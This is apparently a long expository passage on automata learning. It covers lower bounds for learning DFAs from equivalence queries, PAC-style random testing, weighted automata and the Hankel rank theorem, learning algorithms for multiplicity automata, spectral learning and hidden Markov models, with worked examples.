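Each string in the family consists of *n* blocks, and each block has two halves of *n* bits. The target language has one secret position for each block, and it contains a string if the two halves of every block have the same bit at that block's secret position. For instance, with *n* = 3 and secret positions 2, 1 and 3, the halves of the first block must have the same second bit, and the other bits of that block don't matter. There are *n*ⁿ such languages, and each has a DFA with 3*n*² + 2 states.

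Two sorts of string let the teacher give useless counterexamples:

- In a *matched* string, the two halves of every block are identical. Every target accepts it.
- In a *mismatched* string, the halves of every block differ in more than a quarter of their positions. At most a fraction (3/4)ⁿ of the targets accept it.

A DFA with polynomially many states can't store the first half of a block exactly. There must be two halves *x* and *y* that differ in more than a quarter of their positions but lead to the same state, so the DFA can't distinguish the block *xx* from the block *yx*. The same happens in every block, so a DFA of this size that accepts all matched strings also accepts some mismatched string.

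So whatever the learner proposes, the teacher can return either a matched string that the hypothesis rejects or a mismatched string that it accepts. A matched string eliminates none of the possible targets, and a mismatched string eliminates at most a fraction (3/4)ⁿ of them. For *n* = 100, each target has a DFA with 30,002 states. Even if the learner is allowed to propose machines with a million states, each answer eliminates at most about one target in three trillion.

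A learner that knew this family could find the target quickly with membership queries. It would take a matched string, flip one bit and query the result. The answer is "no" exactly when the bit is at a secret position, so for *n* = 100 the learner needs fewer than 10,000 queries.

Angluin's proof needs no unproven assumption about computation, but it requires the hypotheses to be DFAs and lets the teacher pick the least helpful counterexample. Ibarra and Jiang (1988), in *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples*, found that equivalence queries are enough if the teacher always returns the lexicographically first counterexample. Always returning a shortest counterexample doesn't make the problem easier, because all the strings in Angluin's family have the same length, so the teacher can still choose among them.

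Angluin called the uninformative counterexamples "approximate fingerprints", because only a tiny fraction of the targets classify such a string as the hypothesis does. In *On the Power of Equivalence Queries*, Gavaldà (1994) proved the converse of Angluin's theorem. If a class of languages has no approximate fingerprints, a learner can identify its members with polynomially many equivalence queries, although it may need a lot of computation between them.

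### Random tests in place of equivalence queries

Angluin replaces the equivalence query with the random test described earlier, and any string on which the hypothesis and the target disagree serves as the counterexample. The learner may run many such tests before it stops, and each one is another chance to accept a bad hypothesis, so the number of strings to draw must take this repeated risk into account.

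Let ε now be the highest acceptable error rate (not the empty string), and let δ be the acceptable probability of ending up with a hypothesis whose error rate exceeds ε. If the current hypothesis has an error rate above ε, the probability that *q* independent draws all miss the errors is at most (1 − ε)^*q* ≤ e^(−ε*q*).

The learner doesn't know in advance how many tests it will run, so it can't divide δ equally among them. Instead it allows a failure probability of δ/2 for the first test, δ/4 for the second and δ/2ⁱ for the *i*-th. However many tests there are, these add up to at most δ. For the *i*-th test it therefore needs e^(−ε*q*) ≤ δ/2ⁱ, and taking logarithms gives the number of draws:

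*qᵢ* = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2), rounded up.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first test takes 100 × (2.996 + 0.693), or about 369 draws. Each later test takes about 69 more than the one before, so the tenth takes 993. For the even-even language, L* runs at most four tests, which take 1,893 draws in total. Halving ε doubles the number of draws. Reducing δ adds few draws because δ appears only inside a logarithm.

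The guarantee applies only to the distribution that the strings come from. Suppose the target is the 20-bit password and the learner draws 20-bit strings uniformly. The first hypothesis rejects everything, and the chance that 369 draws include the password is about 0.035%, so the learner will almost certainly accept this hypothesis. The guarantee still holds, because the hypothesis is wrong on fewer than one string in a million, but the hypothesis misses the only string in the language. To detect an error this rare, the learner would need ε below 1/1,048,576, and the first test alone would take about 3.9 million draws, more than the 1,048,576 queries needed to try every password.

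Drawing the test strings from a different distribution changes which errors the test can detect. If the strings came from a log of successful logins, the first draw would be the password. But a machine that accepts every string would pass a test on that log, because the log contains only accepted strings.

### Teachers with gaps and learners with advice

Random tests weaken the equivalence query, and other recent work changes the membership query. Laumen and colleagues let the teacher answer "don't care" when the application allows either result. Stan and colleagues study a teacher that also knows how one string's membership depends on another's.

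Their example has two tokens at opposite ends of a track with an even number of cells. At each step, both tokens move one cell in opposite directions. The task is to prove that they never land on the same cell, however long the track is. A string describes where the tokens are, and the proof needs a regular language that contains every starting position, contains no position from which the tokens could collide at the next step, and has no move leading out of it. The strings with an even number of cells between the tokens form such a language, because every move keeps this number even and a collision requires exactly one cell between them.

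Other languages might also work, so the teacher can't always say whether a string belongs to the answer. But if a move leads from *w*₁ to *w*₂, the teacher can tell the learner that any valid language containing *w*₁ must also contain *w*₂. Such a pair can also serve as a counterexample when the hypothesis accepts *w*₁ but rejects *w*₂. The learner leaves the unknown cells of its observation table open, and they are filled in consistently by a SAT solver, which is like an SMT solver but handles only true-or-false values. The resulting DFA may not be the smallest, but any language with the three properties proves that the system is safe.

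Fica and Otop keep the complete teacher and give the learner extra information. They argue that better versions of L* can save only so many queries, because identifying one of exponentially many possible machines takes a minimum amount of information. In their framework, some of that information comes from rewriting rules. Under each rule, replacing one piece of text with another, anywhere in a string, never changes whether the string is in the language. A realistic rule for a network protocol might be that closing a connection twice has the same effect as closing it once.

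Three rules hold for the even-even language: delete `aa`, delete `bb`, and replace `ba` with `ab`. Applied in any order until none applies, they reduce every string to the empty string, `a`, `b` or `ab`. The learner therefore needs only four membership queries instead of the 17 in the earlier run.

The learner can also use the rules to reject wrong hypotheses, because the two sides of a rule must lead to the same state from every state. The two-state hypothesis from the earlier run fails because `bb` takes it from the start state to state `a`, while deleting `bb` would leave it at the start. The three-state hypothesis also fails, because `aa` takes it from state `b` to the start state instead of back to `b`. The learner therefore submits only the correct machine to the teacher as an equivalence query.

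These three rules almost determine the answer, and real advice would cover less. Fica and Otop report substantial savings in their experiments, but warn that wrong advice can prevent the learner from finding the target. The learner uses a rule without checking it against the teacher, so an error in the rule leads to errors in its answers.

### A comparison of data requirements

The hardness results concern worst cases. Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026), in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, measured how three kinds of learner perform on machines that people had specified for other purposes. They took benchmarks from SYNTCOMP, a competition for software that constructs controllers from logical specifications, and built a target machine from each one. The learners were:

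- L*, with random walks through the input space in place of equivalence queries.
- RPNI, the passive state-merging method, with 5,000 to 30,000 traces. A trace is a record of 20 steps of inputs and outputs.
- A state-space model, a neural network that keeps a vector of numbers, multiplies it by a fixed matrix at each step and adds a contribution from the current input. Gradient descent adjusted its random starting values over up to 1,000 passes through 9,000 traces.

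L* reproduced 77.3% of the benchmarks perfectly, RPNI 56.0% and the state-space models 33.3%. The results vary a great deal between benchmarks, as these five show:

| Benchmark | L*: accuracy, queries | RPNI: accuracy, traces | State-space model: accuracy, trace presentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| arbiter | 100%, 888 | 100%, 5,000 | 100%, 1,800,000 |
| KitchenTimerV3 | 100%, 11,775 | 93.5%, 30,000 | 1.1%, 8,100,000 |
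| collector_v2 | 100%, 4,345 | 6.5%, 30,000 | 100%, 8,100,000 |
| box-real | 100%, 291,353 | 100%, 5,000 | 30.3%, 8,100,000 |
| chain-simple-10 | no successful run | 63.0%, 15,000 | 94.8%, 8,100,000 |

Fishell and colleagues conclude that state-space models need orders of magnitude more data than the other methods. Their numbers support a narrower claim, because the columns count different things. A figure of 8.1 million for a state-space model means 900 passes through the same 9,000 traces, so the model saw about as many distinct traces as RPNI. RPNI always received at least 5,000, even where a few hundred might have been enough. The accuracy scores also measure different things. For L* and RPNI, accuracy is the share of traces generated by the learned machine that the original accepts, while for a state-space model it is the share of test traces on which the model predicts every output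 correctly. The experiment also doesn't show what the state-space models would have learned from millions of distinct traces.

L* failed on about a fifth of the benchmarks, even though its teacher was noise-free and could answer any question. Fishell and colleagues counted runs that timed out as failures. On a few other benchmarks, L* finished with an accuracy between 94.9% and 99.4%. Since the teacher was noise-free, the most likely explanation for these errors is that the random walks missed a counterexample and L* stopped too early.

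The state-space models' poor results don't come from a lack of expressive power. Fishell and colleagues prove that a state-space model can reproduce any Moore machine, a finite automaton that emits an output in each state, provided that its input at each step encodes both the machine's current state and the current symbol. They used this construction to initialize models for a harder task, in which a controller must also keep an unlimited count of the requests it has granted, something no finite automaton can do exactly. Models initialized from the automaton for the simpler controller reached 90% accuracy an average of 243 passes earlier than models initialized with random values.

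## What replaces states when a machine outputs numbers?

L* works because the target's table has finitely many different rows. A target that gives each string a number can easily have infinitely many. One example is the function that counts the `a`'s in a string. When the learner queries values instead of yes-or-no answers, it gets 0 for ε, 1 for `a`, 2 for `aa` and 3 for `aaa`. Each of these prefixes has a row that matches no earlier one, so the learner promotes one extension after another and never reaches its first hypothesis.

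The function is still easy to compute by keeping a running total and adding 1 at every `a`. A weighted automaton has this kind of memory. Instead of a current state, it keeps a short list of numbers, and each symbol updates the list by a fixed rule that uses multiplication and addition. Balle and Mohri, in *Learning Weighted Automata*, list speech recognition, image processing and bioinformatics among the uses of these automata.

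### From a current state to a vector of weights

A weighted automaton with *n* states, which some papers call a multiplicity automaton, consists of:

- an initial vector α with *n* numbers,
- a matrix *M*(*s*) with *n* rows and *n* columns for each symbol *s*,
- a final vector η with *n* numbers.

To find the value of a string, start with α, multiply it by the matrix of each symbol in turn, and multiply the result by η:

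*f*(*s*₁*s*₂…*sₖ*) = α *M*(*s*₁) *M*(*s*₂) … *M*(*sₖ*) η.

Below, *M*(*w*) stands for the product of the matrices for the symbols of *w*, and [[*c*, *d*], [*e*, *g*]] is the matrix with rows (*c*, *d*) and (*e*, *g*). Multiplying the vector (*p*, *q*) by this matrix gives (*pc* + *qe*, *pd* + *qg*).

Every DFA is a weighted automaton. Its initial vector has a 1 for the start state, its matrices have a 1 wherever a symbol leads from one state to another, its final vector has a 1 for each accepting state, and all other entries are 0. With the states of the even-even machine in the order ε, `a`, `b`, `ab`, reading `abba` changes the vector from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 0) and back to (1, 0, 0, 0). The final vector is also (1, 0, 0, 0), so the value is 1, which means "accept".

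In general, several entries can be non-zero at once, as if the machine followed many paths in parallel. The weight of a path is the product of its initial weight, its transition weights and its final weight. The value of a string is the sum of the weights of all its paths. In a three-state example by Balle and Mohri, three paths for `ab` have the weights 12, 36 and 4, so `ab` has the value 52.

Two states are enough to count `a`'s. The machine starts in a state called "waiting". At each `a` it can either stay there or move to "counted", where it remains. All non-zero weights are 1, and only "counted" has a non-zero final weight. A string with five `a`'s then has five paths that end in "counted", one for each `a` at which the machine can move. The initial vector is (1, 0), the final vector is (0, 1), the matrix for `a` is [[1, 1], [0, 1]], and the matrix for `b` is the identity [[1, 0], [0,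 1]], which changes nothing. After *k* `a`'s the vector is (1, *k*).

### The Hankel matrix and the rank theorem

The Hankel matrix of a function *f* is the infinite table from the first section with numbers in place of 0s and 1s: the entry for prefix *u* and suffix *v* is *f*(*uv*). Here is a corner of it for the counting function:

| Prefix | ε | `a` | `b` | `aa` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
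| `a` | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| `b` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| `aa` | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| `aaa` | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

There are infinitely many different rows, but each is a *linear combination* of the rows of ε and `a`, meaning a sum of multiples of them. For example, the row of `aa` is twice the row of `a` minus the row of ε, and the row of `aaa` is three times the row of `a` minus twice the row of ε. Rows are *linearly independent* if none is a linear combination of the others. The *rank* of a matrix is the largest number of linearly independent rows it contains, which always equals the largest number of linearly independent columns. The Hankel matrix of the counting function has rank 2.

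The rank of the Hankel matrix plays the role that the number of equivalence classes plays for DFAs. A weighted automaton with *n* states can compute a function on strings exactly when the function's Hankel matrix has rank at most *n*. *Nonlinear Weighted Finite Automata* (Li, Rabusseau and Precup, 2017) credits this theorem to Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974). The theorem holds for weights from any *field*, a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as the real numbers.

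For one direction, suppose that *f* has a weighted automaton with *n* states. Cutting a string into *u* and *v* also cuts the formula for its value:

*f*(*uv*) = (α *M*(*u*)) (*M*(*v*) η).

The first factor is a vector of *n* numbers that depends only on *u*, and the second is one that depends only on *v*. Placed side by side, one for each suffix, the second vectors form a table with *n* infinitely long rows. The row of *u* in the Hankel matrix is a linear combination of these *n* rows, with the entries of α *M*(*u*) as multipliers, so the matrix has rank at most *n*. As Li and colleagues point out, α *M*(*u*) contains everything about *u* needed to predict *f*(*uv*) for any suffix *v*.

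For the other direction, suppose that the rank is *r*. Then there are *r* suffixes *y*₁, …, *yᵣ* whose columns generate all the other columns as linear combinations. For each prefix *u*, let

*q*(*u*) = (*f*(*uy*₁), …, *f*(*uyᵣ*))

be the part of its row that lies in these columns. Now take a symbol *s*. The column of the suffix *syᵢ* is a linear combination of the *r* chosen columns, with the same multipliers in every row. In row *u* this column contains *f*(*usyᵢ*), which is also the *i*-th entry of *q*(*us*). So if the *i*-th column of *M*(*s*) consists of the multipliers for *syᵢ*, then *q*(*us*) = *q*(*u*) *M*(*s*) for every prefix *u*.

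The automaton starts with the vector *q*(ε) and therefore holds *q*(*w*) after reading *w*. The column of the suffix ε is also a linear combination of the chosen columns. The coefficients form the final vector, whose product with *q*(*w*) is *f*(*w*). This automaton has *r* states, and adding states with zero weights extends it to any larger number *n*.

Some functions have infinite rank and therefore no weighted automaton. *Hankel Matrices for Weighted Visibly Pushdown Automata* (Labai and Makowsky, 2015) gives the example of a function that is 1 on balanced strings of brackets and 0 on all other strings. A prefix of only opening brackets and a suffix of only closing brackets form a balanced string exactly when they have the same length. The part of the matrix for these prefixes and suffixes therefore has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so its infinitely many rows are linearly independent.

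### Rebuilding the counting automaton from a few values

The second half of the proof is also a recipe. For the counting function, choose ε and `a` both as prefixes and as suffixes. The corresponding block of the Hankel matrix is

*H* = [[0, 1], [1, 2]].

Its two rows are independent, so it has the full rank of 2, and these two columns generate all the others. Next, insert an `a` between each prefix and suffix. The four strings become `a`, `aa`, `aa` and `aaa`, and their values form the shifted block

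*Hₐ* = [[1, 2], [2, 3]].

The rows of *H* are *q*(ε) and *q*(`a`), and the rows of *Hₐ* are *q*(`a`) and *q*(`aa`). So the matrix for `a` must satisfy *H* *M*(`a`) = *Hₐ*. Since the first row of *H* is (0, 1), the second row of *M*(`a`) has to be (1, 2). The second row of *H* is (1, 2), so the first row of *M*(`a`) plus twice its second row has to give (2, 3), which makes the first row (0, −1):

*M*(`a`) = [[0, −1], [1, 2]].

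Inserting a `b` changes none of the values, so the shifted block for `b` equals *H*, and *M*(`b`) is the identity. The initial vector is *q*(ε) = (0, 1). The final vector is (1, 0), because the first entry of *q*(*w*) is the value of *w*.

On the string `aa`, the vector changes from (0, 1) to (1, 2), then to (2, 3), and the machine's final vector picks out the first entry of (2, 3), which is 2. After *k* `a`'s the vector is (*k*, *k* + 1), the count so far and the count if one more `a` followed. The values of eight strings determine the machine. The values of ε, `a`, `aa` and `aaa` fill *H* and *Hₐ*, and those of `b`, `ab`, `ba` and `aba` fill the shifted block for `b`.

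This automaton's vector, (*k*, *k* + 1), is what you get by multiplying (1, *k*), the vector of the automaton with the states "waiting" and "counted", by [[0, 1], [1, 1]]. The two machines store the same information in different coordinates. *A Canonical Form for Weighted Automata and Applications to Approximate Minimization* (Balle, Panangaden and Precup, 2015) cites a theorem that any two minimal weighted automata for the same function differ only by an invertible change of coordinates. A minimal DFA is unique up to the names of its states, but changing coordinates gives infinitely many weighted automata for the same function.

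### One round of learning

The recipe starts with the right prefixes and suffixes already chosen, but a learner has to find them, using the same two kinds of query as L*. Its hypotheses are now weighted automata, and the membership query becomes a value query, which returns the target's value for a string. The literature often still calls this a "membership query" because the two are the same for a function whose only values are 0 and 1, as the entry *Learning Automata* in the Encyclopedia of Algorithms notes.

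*Learning behaviors of automata from multiplicity and equivalence queries* (Bergadano and Varricchio, 1994) showed that these two kinds of query are enough to learn a weighted automaton in time polynomial in its size and in the length of the longest counterexample. *Learning functions represented as multiplicity automata* (Beimel, Bergadano and colleagues, 2000) used the rank theorem to design a simpler algorithm that needs fewer queries. Another set of Oxford notes, *Exactly Learning Weighted Automata over a Field*, explains this algorithm.

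The learner keeps equally many prefixes and suffixes, with ε first in both lists, and keeps the rows of their block *H* independent. It builds each hypothesis from *H* and the shifted blocks, as above. The learner can't start this way with the counting function, because ε has the value 0 and a block that contains only a 0 has rank 0. Kaznatcheev and Panangaden, in *Weighted automata are compact and actively learnable*, suggest learning *f* + 1 in such a case and subtracting 1 afterward. So let the target be *g*, which is 1 plus the number of `a`'s.

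The learner asks about ε, `a` and `b`, and gets 1, 2 and 1. With ε as the only prefix and suffix, *H* is the single number 1, the matrix for `a` is the number 2 and the matrix for `b` is the number 1. The first hypothesis therefore starts at 1 and doubles at every `a`. It is correct for all strings with at most one `a`, but the teacher returns the counterexample `aa`, whose value is 3. The learner compares the hypothesis with the target at every point along this string:

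| Part read | Hypothesis | Target |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 1 |
| `a` | 2 | 2 |
| `aa` | 4 | 3 |

The hypothesis goes wrong at the second `a`. The learner adds `a`, the part read before the error, as a new prefix. It also adds a new suffix, which is the symbol where the error occurs followed by the old suffix that revealed it. The old suffix is ε, so the new one is `a`. The block is now [[1, 2], [2, 3]], whose rows are independent, and the shifted block for `a` is [[2, 3], [3, 4]]. Solving for the matrix gives [[0, −1], [1, 2]] again, this time with the initial vector (1, 2).

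This hypothesis is correct. The learner has used two equivalence queries and seven value queries, and it didn't need to query `aa` because the counterexample came with its value. Both matrices leave the vector (1, 1) unchanged, so an automaton that starts from it gives every string the value 1. Subtracting (1, 1) from the initial vector therefore recovers *f*, and the new initial vector, (0, 1), gives exactly the counting automaton from before.

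### Why each counterexample adds a state

Suppose the learner has *n* prefixes and *n* suffixes *y*₁, …, *yₙ*, and the teacher returns a counterexample *z*. After the hypothesis reads a prefix *w* of *z*, its vector is α *M*(*w*). This vector is correct if it equals (*f*(*wy*₁), …, *f*(*wyₙ*)). It is correct at the start, because the initial vector is the row of ε. It is wrong at the end of *z*, because its first entry is the hypothesis's value for *z*, which differs from *f*(*z*). So *z* has a prefix *ws*, where *s* is a single symbol, such that the vector is correct after *w* and wrong after *ws*. Let *yᵢ* be a suffix for which the entry after *ws* is wrong.

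The learner adds the prefix *w* and the suffix *syᵢ*. This raises the rank of the block by one, because the new row is not a linear combination of the old ones. Suppose it were. Its entries in the old columns are those of α *M*(*w*), because the vector was still correct there. In the new column, the old rows contain the values from which the learner computed *M*(*s*), so the same combination would give the *i*-th entry of α *M*(*w*) *M*(*s*). That entry is the hypothesis's prediction for *wsyᵢ*, which is wrong, so the new row cannot be such a combination.

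If the target's Hankel matrix has rank *r*, the block has at most *r* independent rows, so the learner must finish. *On Optimal Learning Algorithms for Multiplicity Automata* (Bisht, Bshouty and Mazzawi, 2006) gives an algorithm in which the learner's first hypothesis is that every string has the value 0, which avoids the obstacle with ε. Each counterexample then adds one to the block's rank, so the learner asks at most *r* + 1 equivalence queries. For an alphabet of *k* symbols and counterexamples of up to *m* symbols, it asks on the order of (*k* + log *m*)*r*² value queries.

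The term *kr*² comes from the shifted blocks, and the logarithm comes from a binary search for the faulty step, as in Rivest and Schapire's version of L*. But here, testing one position means checking a whole vector, which takes up to *r* queries instead of one. With *r* = 100, 10 symbols and counterexamples of up to 1,000 symbols, the blocks have 110,000 cells and the searches take about 50,000 queries. The total is about 160,000, compared with a bound of about 111,000 for a DFA with 100 states.

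Bisht and colleagues also proved that no other method can use far fewer queries. A learner that works over every field needs at least (*k* − 1)*r*² queries, or 90,000 in this example. The matrices contain *kr*² numbers, and a change of coordinates can account for only *r*² of them. That leaves (*k* − 1)*r*² numbers to learn, and each query returns only one number.

Another algorithm by Bisht and colleagues uses fewer equivalence queries. Before submitting a hypothesis, the learner inserts every short string between its prefixes and suffixes and checks the hypothesis's values on the resulting strings with its own queries. If the hypothesis passes, the next counterexample yields several new independent rows at once. This reduces the number of equivalence queries to order *r* log *k* / log *r*, and no polynomial-time learner can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

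### The two tables side by side

| | L* | Learner for weighted automata |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the table | 0 or 1 | numbers |
| Rows of the state prefixes | all different | linearly independent |
| Row of an extension | equals the row of one state prefix | is a linear combination of their rows |
| Transition | leads to one next state | spreads weight over all the states |
| Memory while reading | one state | a vector |
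| Effect of a counterexample | at least one new state | at least one new independent row and column |
| Number of states at the end | number of equivalence classes | rank of the Hankel matrix |

The learner for weighted automata can also need more columns than L*. For the even-even language, L* finished with four state prefixes and three suffixes. In those three columns the row of `ab` contains only zeros, which makes it different from the other rows. But a row of zeros is never independent, since it equals zero times any other row, so the learner for weighted automata needs a fourth suffix, such as `ab`. With ε, `a`, `b` and `ab` as both prefixes and suffixes, the block is the identity matrix, and each transition matrix is the DFA's transition table written with 0s and 1s.

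The new learner also has no separate step for closing the table. Any list of *n* numbers is a linear combination of *n* independent rows of length *n*, so a square block is always closed in the new sense. Every new state in the basic algorithm therefore comes from a counterexample.

### When the rank is smaller than the number of DFA states

Since every DFA is a weighted automaton, the rank is never larger than the number of states in the minimal DFA. For the even-even language, both numbers are 4. For the language that contains only a secret 20-bit password, the minimal DFA has 22 states and the rank is 21. The rank is smaller because the state that the DFA enters after a wrong bit has a row of zeros, so a weighted automaton can represent it by the zero vector.

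The reduction in states can be much larger. One example is the set of strings whose tenth symbol from the end is `a`. A DFA for this set needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states because it must keep track of the last ten symbols, any of which may turn out to be the tenth from the end. A nondeterministic automaton (NFA), which may have several possible next states and accepts a string if at least one path ends in an accepting state, needs only 11. At each `a`, it can either stay in its start state or leave and count nine more symbols. Only a path that leaves at the tenth symbol from the end can finish in the accepting state, so each string has either one accepting path or none. Giving every transition the weight 1 therefore turns the NFA into an 11-state weighted automaton that outputs 1 for strings in the set and 0 for all others.

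Bergadano and Varricchio emphasise this case, in which an NFA never has more than one accepting path for a string. Their algorithm learns the language from a number of queries polynomial in the NFA's 11 states, while L* would have to build all 1,024 states of the minimal DFA. The saving can't be more than exponential. If the rank is *r*, the entries in *r* suitable columns determine a prefix's whole row, and for a language these entries are 0 or 1. So there are at most 2ʳ different rows, and the minimal DFA has at most 2ʳ states.

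Kaznatcheev and Panangaden compare weighted automata with NFAs in general, using arithmetic on 0 and 1 where 1 + 1 = 0. In this arithmetic, a weighted automaton accepts a string when the number of its accepting paths is odd. One of their examples accepts a string of bits if it contains an odd number of pairs of 1s exactly *n* positions apart. It has *n* + 2 states, while every NFA for the same language has at least 2^(*n*/2 − 2). For *n* = 40, that is 42 states compared with at least 262,144.

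A weighted automaton can also need far more states than an NFA. For a language that contains a string of 2*n* bits exactly when its two halves differ, there is an NFA with 2*n* + 2 states. It guesses a position at which the halves differ and checks only that position. The Hankel matrix restricted to prefixes and suffixes of *n* bits has 0s on the diagonal and 1s everywhere else, so its 2ⁿ rows are linearly independent. For *n* = 40, the NFA has 82 states and the weighted automaton has more than a trillion.

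### Negative weights and inexact values

A weighted automaton is often harder to interpret than a larger DFA. Its states needn't correspond to anything specific that the machine has read, and Balle and Mohri note that minimal weighted automata often have many transitions. With 100 states and 10 symbols, a DFA has 1,000 transitions, while a weighted automaton can have 100,000. Some weights may also be negative. In one of Balle and Mohri's examples, an automaton's third state can be removed because the function computed from it is the difference between the functions computed from the other two. When a machine contains such differences, its weights can't be read as path counts or probabilities, even if all its outputs are positive.

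In some applications negative weights make no sense, and there the method can fail altogether. Suppose the counting automaton may use only the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The machine with the states "waiting" and "counted" is a solution, but a learner that builds its states from rows of the Hankel matrix won't find it. The row of `aa` is twice the row of `a` minus the row of ε, and without subtraction no combination of these two rows produces it. The row of any longer string of `a`'s can't be built from earlier rows either. In the column of a suffix with *j* `a`'s, the row for *k* `a`'s contains *k* + *j*, so a combination of earlier rows can match it for every *j* only if the multipliers add up to 1. With natural numbers, one multiplier must then be 1 and the rest 0, which just copies an earlier row, and no earlier row has the right entries. The learner would go on adding states forever,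 as L* does.

Daviaud and Johnson study this problem in general in *Feasibility of Learning Weighted Automata on a Semiring* (2025). A semiring is a number system with addition and multiplication but not necessarily subtraction, and the natural numbers are one of their examples. They classify functions by whether an automaton built in Angluin's style, from queries and finite systems of linear equations, can compute them. They warn that even where such an automaton exists, there may be no effective algorithm for finding it.

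Exact learning also depends on exact values. If a small error changes the matrix for `a` from [[0, −1], [1, 2]] to [[0, −1], [1, 2.001]], the automaton gives a string of ten `a`'s the value 10.17 instead of 10, and a string of a hundred `a`'s the value 373 instead of 100. Each step multiplies the error from earlier steps. A DFA can't accumulate error this way, because after every symbol it is in exactly one of its states.

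Errors can also make the rank meaningless. For the prefixes and suffixes ε, `a` and `aa`, the block of the counting function is [[0, 1, 2], [1, 2, 3], [2, 3, 4]], and its rank is 2. If the learner receives 4.001 instead of 4 for `aaaa`, the three rows become independent, and the learner adds a third state because of an error of one part in 4,000. Balle, Quattoni and Carreras observe in *Local Loss Optimization in Operator Models* (2012) that a block estimated from random samples will in general have full rank with high probability, whatever the rank of the true block. A learner working from estimates therefore has to decide whether a row is far enough from a combination of the others to justify a new state, usually by using the singular value decomposition.

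## Can a weighted automaton be learned from random samples alone?

A learner can ask value queries only if someone can answer them. Often it has just a collection of strings, such as sentences or DNA sequences, drawn from an unknown random process. If the target function *f* gives the probability of each string, the learner can estimate *f*(*w*) by the share of sampled strings equal to *w*. Spectral learning fills a block of the Hankel matrix with these estimates and solves for an automaton, much as the learner in the previous section did with exact values.

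### From frequencies to an automaton

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose a finite set of prefixes and a finite set of suffixes, both containing ε.
2. Fill the block *H* with the observed frequency of each string *uv*. For each symbol *s*, fill the shifted block *Hₛ* with the frequencies of the strings *usv*.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of *H* and keep only the *r* largest singular values.
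4. Solve for the initial vector, the symbol matrices and the final vector.

Denis, Gybels and Habrard (2013), in *Dimension-free Concentration Bounds on Hankel Matrices for Spectral Learning*, illustrate step 2 with a sample of just two strings, `a` and `ab`. With ε, `a` and `b` as both prefixes and suffixes, the block is:

| Prefix | ε | `a` | `b` |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| `a` | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
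| `b` | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The singular value decomposition in step 3 splits the matrix *H* into a sum of layers. Each layer is a single pattern across the columns, repeated in every row with its own multiplier, so it has rank 1. The patterns of different layers are perpendicular, and a layer's singular value measures its size. Adding the *r* largest layers gives the matrix of rank *r* closest to *H*.

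Let *R* be the matrix whose *r* columns are the patterns of these layers. Multiplying a row of *H* by *R* compresses it to *r* numbers, which become the automaton's vector for that prefix. The matrix for *s* should therefore satisfy

*H R M*(*s*) = *Hₛ R*.

There are usually more prefixes than unknowns in each column of *M*(*s*), and noisy estimates rarely allow an exact solution, so the learner chooses the *M*(*s*) that minimizes the sum of squared errors. The initial vector is the row of *H* for ε, multiplied by *R*. The final vector η comes from solving *H R* η = *h*, where *h* is the column for ε.

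The true block must have the same rank as the whole Hankel matrix. If it does, the error in the automaton's weights shrinks at least in proportion to the error in the block, as Balle, Gourdeau and Panangaden (2018) explain in *Bisimulation Metrics for Weighted Automata*. If the block is too small to have that rank, more data won't help.

### What truncation removes, and what it can lose

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly, writing `a` for heads and `b` for tails. Each of the four possible pairs has probability 0.25, so the true block for pairs has two identical rows and therefore rank 1. If a sample of 1,000 pairs contains `aa` 262 times, `ab` 241 times, `ba` 238 times and `bb` 259 times, the estimated block has rank 2, with singular values of 0.500 and 0.021. Dropping the component with the smaller singular value changes the four entries to 0.252, 0.251, 0.249 and 0.248, all closer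 to 0.25 than the raw frequencies.

Truncation works because the true block has only *r* layers, while the random errors spread over all the layers of the estimated block. Quadrupling the data roughly halves the errors but doesn't change the true singular values, so with enough data these become clearly larger than the singular values produced by the errors.

If the learner chooses too high a rank, it treats noise as structure. Solving for the matrices also requires dividing by the singular values, so a very small singular value greatly magnifies any error in its layer.

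Too low a rank can be just as harmful, because a layer that contributes little to the block may matter a great deal elsewhere. For example, a coin might be fair with probability 0.999 and otherwise land on `a` every time. The block for pairs has singular values of about 0.5 and 0.0005. If the learner drops the second, its model is a nearly fair coin. After 20 `a`'s in a row, this model still gives the next `a` a probability of about one half, when the correct probability is 99.95%. With 1,000 pairs, noise like that in the previous example would be 42 times as large as the singular value the learner needs to keep. Reducing the noise to the size of that singular value would take well over a million pairs.

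Kulesza, Rao and Singh showed in *Low-Rank Spectral Learning* (2014) that prediction errors can be arbitrarily large even when the omitted singular values are arbitrarily small. They identified two causes and proved that the omitted values limit the error when neither is present. In practice the true rank is usually unknown, so researchers commonly choose a model's rank by comparing models of different ranks on data held back from training.

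### Hidden Markov models are weighted automata

A hidden Markov model (HMM) has a finite set of states. At each step it emits a symbol and then moves to a next state, each with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states.

For example, someone has two loaded coins. The first lands on `a` 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. The person picks one at random and, after every toss, switches to the other with probability 10%. The model consists of an initial distribution π, a transition matrix *T* and an emission matrix *O*, which has a row for each state and a column for each symbol:

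- π = (0.5, 0.5)
- *T* = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.1, 0.9]]
- *O* = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.2, 0.8]]

This becomes a weighted automaton if the weight from one state to another under a symbol is the probability of emitting the symbol and then making that move. For `a`, the weights are *M*(`a`) = [[0.72, 0.08], [0.02, 0.18]]. The initial vector is π, and the final vector is (1, 1). Multiplying π by *M*(`a`) gives (0.37, 0.13), and multiplying by *M*(`a`) again gives (0.269, 0.053). The final vector sums these two entries, so a sequence begins with `aa` with probability 0.322.

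Any HMM with *m* hidden states can be converted into an *m*-state weighted automaton in the same way. The automaton computes the probability that a sequence begins with a given string, and by the rank theorem the Hankel matrix of this function has rank at most *m*.

### Learning from three consecutive observations

The usual way to fit an HMM is the Baum–Welch algorithm, a case of expectation maximization (EM). It starts with a guess at the parameters, estimates how likely each hidden state is at each step, adjusts the parameters to fit these estimates, and repeats. It can get stuck at parameters that no small change improves, even though better ones exist.

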